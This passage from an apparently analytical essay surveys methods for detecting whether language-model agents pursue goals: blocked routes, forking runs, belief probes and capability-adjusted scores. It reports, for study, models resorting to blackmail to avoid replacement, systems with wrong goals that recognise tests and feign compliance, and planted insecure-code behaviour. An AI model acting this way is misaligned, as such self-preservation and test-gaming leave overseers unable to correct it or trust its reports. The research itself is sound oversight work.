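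Suppose next that the investigator blocks the system's usual route to an outcome, and that a goal-directed system finds another route with probability 0.7, while a system without a goal finds one by chance with probability 0.1. If the system still reaches the outcome, the ratio is 7 to 1 in favour of a goal, and the undecided person should move to 88% confidence that the system has one. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1 against a goal.

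A high variance share barely helps distinguish a clumsy agent from a system that isn't an agent. It would take 17 independent findings this weak to outweigh one successful detour, and variance shares from similar tasks are hardly independent. The share may be more useful for detecting a stable wrong goal, which should make errors repeat more often.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives rough predictions for six tests. "Change the reward" means telling the system that a different outcome now counts as success, without retraining it.

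| Explanation | Supply missing facts | Add computation, or restate the goal | Block the usual route | Change the reward | Ask for beliefs before the action | Read internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, noisy beliefs | Most errors disappear | Helps only if thinking corrects the beliefs | Finds another way to the right outcome | Pursues the new outcome, with similar errors | False beliefs that vary and fit the actions | Same goal, varying picture of the situation |
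| Right goal, too little computation | Little change | More computation reduces errors | Finds another way, given time | Pursues the new outcome, with similar errors | True beliefs, but a poor choice of action | Facts present, best action not worked out |
| Deliberate randomness | Little change | Little change | Spreads its choices over the remaining routes | Stops varying if predictability pays | True beliefs, same on every run | Same goal and same odds on every run |
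| Goal drawn afresh each run | Pursues that run's goal better | Restating may replace the drawn goal | Finds another way to that run's goal | May have no effect | True beliefs, actions fit a different goal each run | Different goal on each run |
| No goal | Helps only if it copies the facts | No reliable change | Stops or wanders | No systematic change | Beliefs don't explain the actions | Nothing goal-like that affects the actions |
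| Stable wrong goal | Wrong outcome remains | Reaches the wrong outcome more reliably | Finds another way to the wrong outcome | Complies only where that serves its goal | True beliefs, possibly misreported | Same unintended goal on every run |

No single column of the table separates all six explanations. Blocking the system's route is the best test of whether it has a goal at all, but this identifies the goal only if the investigator can see where the detours lead. Supplying facts is less decisive, because it would also help a look-up program. Adding computation and restating the goal test different things, so they need separate trials. If an agent's errors disappear when the investigator repeats its instructions just before the decision, the agent had probably lost the goal over a long context, and extra thinking time alone might not have helped.

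Tests with blocked routes provide some evidence. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between GPT-OSS-20B and its goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, as a goal-directed system would. But the instructions explained what keys and doors do, and the whole grid was visible from the start, so the model never had to adapt to an unexpected obstacle. A stronger test would lock the door after the model had set off.

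Asking a model what it believes works only if it answers honestly, a limitation that also affects the MASK benchmark. A system with a wrong goal may also recognise any of these tests and behave as its developers want.

### When beliefs and actions come apart

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, combined several of these tests. They used the same small model, GPT-OSS-20B, in one 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. From 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions, they estimated what the model believed about its situation and how much it valued each position. They then split the shortfall of each action, measured in those values, into two parts:

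EXPECTED SHORTFALL = BELIEF-ACTION GAP + COST OF NOT KNOWING

Suppose an agent thinks it is in cell 1 with probability 0.6 and in cell 2 with probability 0.4. Moving right is worth 1 in cell 1 and nothing in cell 2, and moving up is worth the reverse. The best choice is to move right, for an expected value of 0.6. An agent that knew its position would always get 1, so uncertainty lowers the expected value by 0.4. If the agent moves up instead, its expected value falls by a further 0.2, which is the belief-action gap. The treasure seeker would have no gap because it always acts on its best guess, while a system that acts without regard to its beliefs would usually have a large one.

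Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its actions fit its estimated beliefs better (the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27), even though those beliefs looked less precise (the loss from not knowing rose from 0.21 to 0.31). We'd expect roughly this result if the model's moves without reasoning suffered from too little computation.

The estimates are unreliable, though. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its choices, and those values predicted its moves in new situations only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Picking one of the four moves at random would give 25%. The gap therefore measures departures from a poor estimate of the model's values. Inferring values from choices can also hide a wrong belief, because a mistake the model makes consistently will look like a preference.

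Okcu and colleagues' tests during the reasoning are more informative. They interrupted the model at many points, made it choose a move immediately, and separately asked it about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions where they had both measurements. Only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of six answers about the current state was correct. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

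So changes in the model's beliefs about the grid explain few of its changes of mind. A persistent false belief could still have contributed to some of the other 95 bad switches. The questions also left out much of what the model might have gotten wrong, such as the length of a route.

Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice often made the model switch to it. Editing the activations was far less effective, since pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no better than pushing them in a random direction.

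This matters for the last column of the table because an investigator may find a goal in a model's activations that has little influence on what the model does. It also suggests that much of the difference between runs is in the text the model has already written, which an investigator can copy.

### The forking test

Copying that text makes it possible to find out when runs diverge. The investigator stops a run halfway, lets the model continue from that point many times, and records how often the continuations, or forks, succeed. Repeating this with the first halves of other runs splits the total variance into two parts. If p is the success rate of the forks from one starting run, then

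TOTAL VARIANCE = VARIANCE OF p BETWEEN STARTING RUNS + AVERAGE OF p(1 − p) WITHIN FORKS

This is a standard identity in probability theory. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, uses it to separate variation between chains of reasoning from variation within them.

A system that succeeds on half its runs has a total variance of 0.25. If it picks its goal at random early in each run, forks from half of the starting runs might succeed 90% of the time and forks from the other half 10% of the time. The variance between starting runs would then be 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total. If the system has one goal and makes random errors throughout, a good first half helps only a little, so the two success rates might be 60% and 40%. The variance between starting runs would then be 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total.

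The same test distinguishes between several of the imaginary systems described in earlier sections. For outcomes measured as distances or temperatures, the variance within forks is the average squared difference between each outcome and the mean for its starting run.

| System, forked halfway | Between starting runs | Within forks | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sampler that controls the heating | 22.5 | 0 | 100% |
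| Machine that never corrects its slips, 100 steps | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Machine that corrects a tenth of each deviation, 100 steps | About 0 | 0.47 | About 0% |

The machine without feedback carries every error from its first 50 steps to the end, so half its variance has already accumulated by the fork. The machine with feedback also makes errors in those steps, but by the end it has removed almost all of their effect. Both machines have the same fixed aim, so the test also gives evidence about whether a system corrects its errors, which the variance share can't show.

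A large share of the variance between starting runs could come from a mistaken belief rather than from the system having drawn a goal. A treasure seeker that inspects the doors at the start and then walks steadily towards one of them would also have all its variance between starting runs, because it formed its mistaken belief before the fork. To separate the two explanations, the investigator can tell every fork where the treasure is. The treasure seeker's forks will turn round, while those of a system with a different goal will carry on.

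The share of variance that lies between starting runs also depends on where the investigator forks them. For any system, the share is zero if the fork comes before the first word and 100% if it comes after the last. Systems differ in how early the share rises, so forking at several points is more informative than forking at one. Small samples also inflate the share. If every starting run truly has a success rate of 50% and the investigator makes ten forks from each, chance alone will make about 10% of the variance appear to lie between starting runs. With 50 forks this drops to 2%, and a standard correction can subtract it. For an agent that edits files or sends messages, the investigator must also restore the files and mailboxes to their state at the fork.

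### What restarting has shown so far

Researchers already restart reasoning in this way, mostly to find which steps matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 times from each sentence of its solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step changed the final answer most.

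Bogdan and colleagues also tried interrupting the model and forcing an answer, which takes less compute. With this method, calculations looked most important instead. A forced answer can miss the influence of a plan that makes a later calculation almost certain, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. The forking test should therefore let runs finish. It also needs more starting runs than Bogdan and colleagues used, because they chose one right and one wrong solution per problem, which is too few to estimate the variance between starting runs.

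*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) has the data closest to what the test requires. The team collected ten solutions to each of 180 maths questions from small Qwen3 models and restarted the models 50 times from every step. With thinking mode off, only 1% to 3% of wrong solutions had a final answer that most restarts reached from every step. With it on, the figure was 12.4% in the smallest model. If most restarts from the first step reach an answer, most fresh runs would also give it, so the error would count as bias. Most of the other wrong answers seem to have become the likely result only partway through the solution.

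The thinking model reached 59% of its wrong answers by a gradual climb and 24% by a sudden one, while sudden climbs were somewhat more common without thinking. Gradual climbs look more like accumulating errors than like an aim drawn at the start. Du and colleagues don't report how much of the variance is between starting runs and how much is within them, but someone could calculate this from the data they have released.

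Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, restarted sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions and sorted the failures into four kinds:

- never discovered: the right answer is never the favourite
- escape: the right answer is the favourite at first, but not at the end
- failed rescue: the right answer becomes the favourite partway through and then loses its lead
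- stochastic miss: the right answer is still the favourite at the end, but the model happens to give another

In a stochastic miss, the model slips late, and supplying facts would hardly help. If the right answer was never the model's leading answer, the failure suggests a missing fact or ability, or possibly a different aim. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixes of these failures, so the difference would not show up in an accuracy score or in a variance share computed from outcomes alone.

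The point at which a model settles on its answer depends on the model and the task. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that an answer often becomes firm in a single step. This step came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model, and 43% to 68% of the way for GPT-OSS-20B. A fork at the midpoint would therefore usually come after Gemma's answer had become firm, but often before GPT-OSS-20B's had. In the grid, Okcu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually, after changing its preferred move six times on average. Scalena and colleagues used forced answers and kept only runs in which reasoning had clearly helped, which may make the change look sharper than it usually is.

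Some answers hardly depend on the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B give an answer at every step of its reasoning, and the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. When the answer never changes, the errors should mostly repeat from run to run.

For agents that act in an environment, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web task to find the last state they shared. For most agents, the first wrong step was usually opening the wrong item's page. Comparing finished runs takes less compute than restarting them, but it doesn't measure how often the failed run would have succeeded from the shared state, so the step it identifies may have made little difference.

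Restarts can also test whether a model's stated goal affects what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a simulated office where they sometimes resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that their own survival was important. Macar and colleagues restarted each run 100 times from every sentence and looked at continuations in which that sentence's idea never came back. Removing the survival sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, but removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

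An investigator shouldn't take a goal stated in a model's reasoning at face value. The result is weaker evidence that the models had no wish to survive, because deleting the sentences that mention a motive may not delete the motive, and the unchanged prompt still described the threatened replacement.

### Comparing performance with ability

Another way to separate a missing goal from a missing ability is to measure the ability first. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

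GOAL-DIRECTEDNESS = (ACTUAL − RANDOM) / (BEST POSSIBLE WITH THE MODEL'S ABILITIES − RANDOM)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose randomly built towers average 15 cm, the model's measured skills should let it build one of 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A low-skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its skills.

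The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues gave the model the subtask of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it measured equally well during the main task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite disturbances, and combining all of these. In spring 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made 30 attempts at each version of each task.

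Most models performed worse than their own abilities predicted, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when it also had to work out which tower to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

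For a 10 cm block, one measurement is off by about 1 cm, while the average of four is off by about 0.5 cm. A model that measures each block only once will rank the blocks differently from run to run and so build different towers. Its beliefs are noisy because it made little effort to improve them, so "noisy beliefs" and "too little computation" can describe the same failure at different stages. Giving the model the true heights would remove the variation between runs, but it wouldn't show why the model hadn't measured more carefully.

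The models' ranking was similar across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower that kept falling. Except for the Gemini models, models with higher scores were more willing to rebuild it. This tests persistence, though rebuilding the same tower is easier than finding another route.

A low score has several possible causes. A model may not see how the subtasks fit together, although the transcripts suggest that most did. Developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model may be giving up some accuracy for a goal that the score doesn't measure. This may even be the right choice, given Vul and colleagues' argument for deciding on few samples. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal could get the same low score as one that makes little effort. Everitt and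 colleagues excluded runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, and these may include the runs in which a model lost its goal altogether. They also excluded thinking models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

Arghal and colleagues built on this work by also judging their grid agent against its decoded beliefs about the grid.

### Whether goals are there to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. Its main target is a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as more goal-directed the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising something. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering at random. They grant that the method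 of Everitt and colleagues, which accounts for an agent's abilities, could in theory handle such cases.

Other objections also apply to Everitt and colleagues' work. One is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and listing every possibility is hopeless. Another is that most measures assume a single agent in an indifferent environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff. An observer can't interpret that move without knowing what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

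The objection about detail is correct, but investigators seldom need a complete description of a goal. They can find out whether the mouse cares about this particular piece by swapping it for another. Arghal and colleagues similarly offered their agent two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The agent took the key on 67% of runs, so "reach the goal" did not fully describe what attracted it. For safety, it may be enough to know whether a system works around the people who try to stop it, whatever its exact reason. The objection about competing agents is harder to answer, because advanced systems will often deal with people and other AI systems that respond to them.

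Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be read from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, so a probe can fail to find a goal even when researchers know it is there. But sorting points into two groups is a minimal goal, and running the networks on examples from both tasks would presumably have shown which task each had learned. The result is also weak evidence about probes that read a model's activations during a task.

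A deeper limit applies to all behavioural tests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns that want into action. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may

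- want tea and choose what they want,
- want coffee and always choose the opposite of what they want, or
- want nothing and choose tea out of fixed habit.

Watching this person in more situations doesn't help, because each description can be extended to cover whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple descriptions doesn't rule out the odd ones either, because the odd ones are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person has to include a long list of wants and biases, while "does whatever they do, out of habit" only has to include the behaviour. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, since how simple a description is depends on the language we write it in.

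The variance debate has this problem because an observer must assume a goal before calling scatter "error". An observer who assumes that the treasure seeker wants the treasure will count its wrong doors as errors, but the seeker might equally want to open the doors in exactly the proportions it does, in which case it makes no errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions they can't get from behaviour alone. The table of predictions relies on some reasonable ones, such as that a system which wants an outcome will usually use new facts to get it. Investigators of AI systems also know how developers trained them, which the proof leaves out. The ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to predict what the current system will do, because all three tea drinkers will order tea tomorrow. It matters more when the system changes, and developers want to know what a more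 capable version of their system will do. A tea drinker who wanted coffee but kept ordering tea by mistake would order coffee once the mistakes stopped.

Even when an agent makes no mistakes, an observer can learn only so much about its goals from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite Bellot and colleagues, who proved bounds on this inference in 2025. Gaps between the agent's picture of the world and the world itself limit the inference, as do changes from familiar situations to new ones. For example, a captain with a wrong chart may steer for an empty stretch of coast. An observer can't tell from the course alone whether the captain wants to land there or thinks there is a harbour, and so can't predict where the ship will go once the captain has a better chart. Asking the agent what it believes and giving it the facts would help here.

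Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the investigator can design the agent's environments and the agent sees everything relevant, behaves optimally and generalises perfectly to new settings. Arghal and colleagues think these strong assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Calibration on known goals

The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for finding a way round an obstacle were invented. Researchers could measure them by training models whose goals they know and checking how often each test gives the right answer. Some models would learn one goal but receive noisy information. Others would learn to pick a goal at random at the start of each run, to pursue one wrong goal, or to imitate typical actions without regard to where they lead. The trainers would match the groups for accuracy and variance share, so that the testers couldn't use either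 to identify a model's group, and wouldn't tell the testers which model was which.

If 28 of 40 models with a goal found a way round an obstacle, and 4 of 40 models without one did, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 7. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 18. Even at the low end, the detour would be much better evidence than the variance share in the invented example.

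Some of this evidence already exists. The small networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimiser partly calibrate the variance share, because the larger ones had a single known objective and still failed mostly through variance. But these networks were not tested with blocked routes or a changed objective, and there was no comparison group without a goal. Okcu and colleagues checked their method for inferring values on the moves of a planning program with a known goal, and it recovered the structure of those moves much better than that of the language model's moves. Rajcic and Søgaard's 1,000 networks also served as a calibration test, and their probes failed it.

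The models altered by Graham and colleagues and by Dubiński and colleagues are closer to real language models, but the researchers planted a kind of behaviour in them, such as writing insecure code, rather than a confirmed goal. None of these studies measured the variance share of language models with known trained-in goals and compared it with the results of the other tests.

Such a calibration would be unreliable if the model hadn't adopted the goal that training rewarded, as happened with the game-playing agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. To confirm the goal, the trainers would have to use some of the tests they were trying to calibrate, or at least observe the model in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions. A goal planted in a few days of extra training may also be easier to detect than one a model picked up gradually,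 so the measured ratios could overstate how well the tests work in the cases that matter most.
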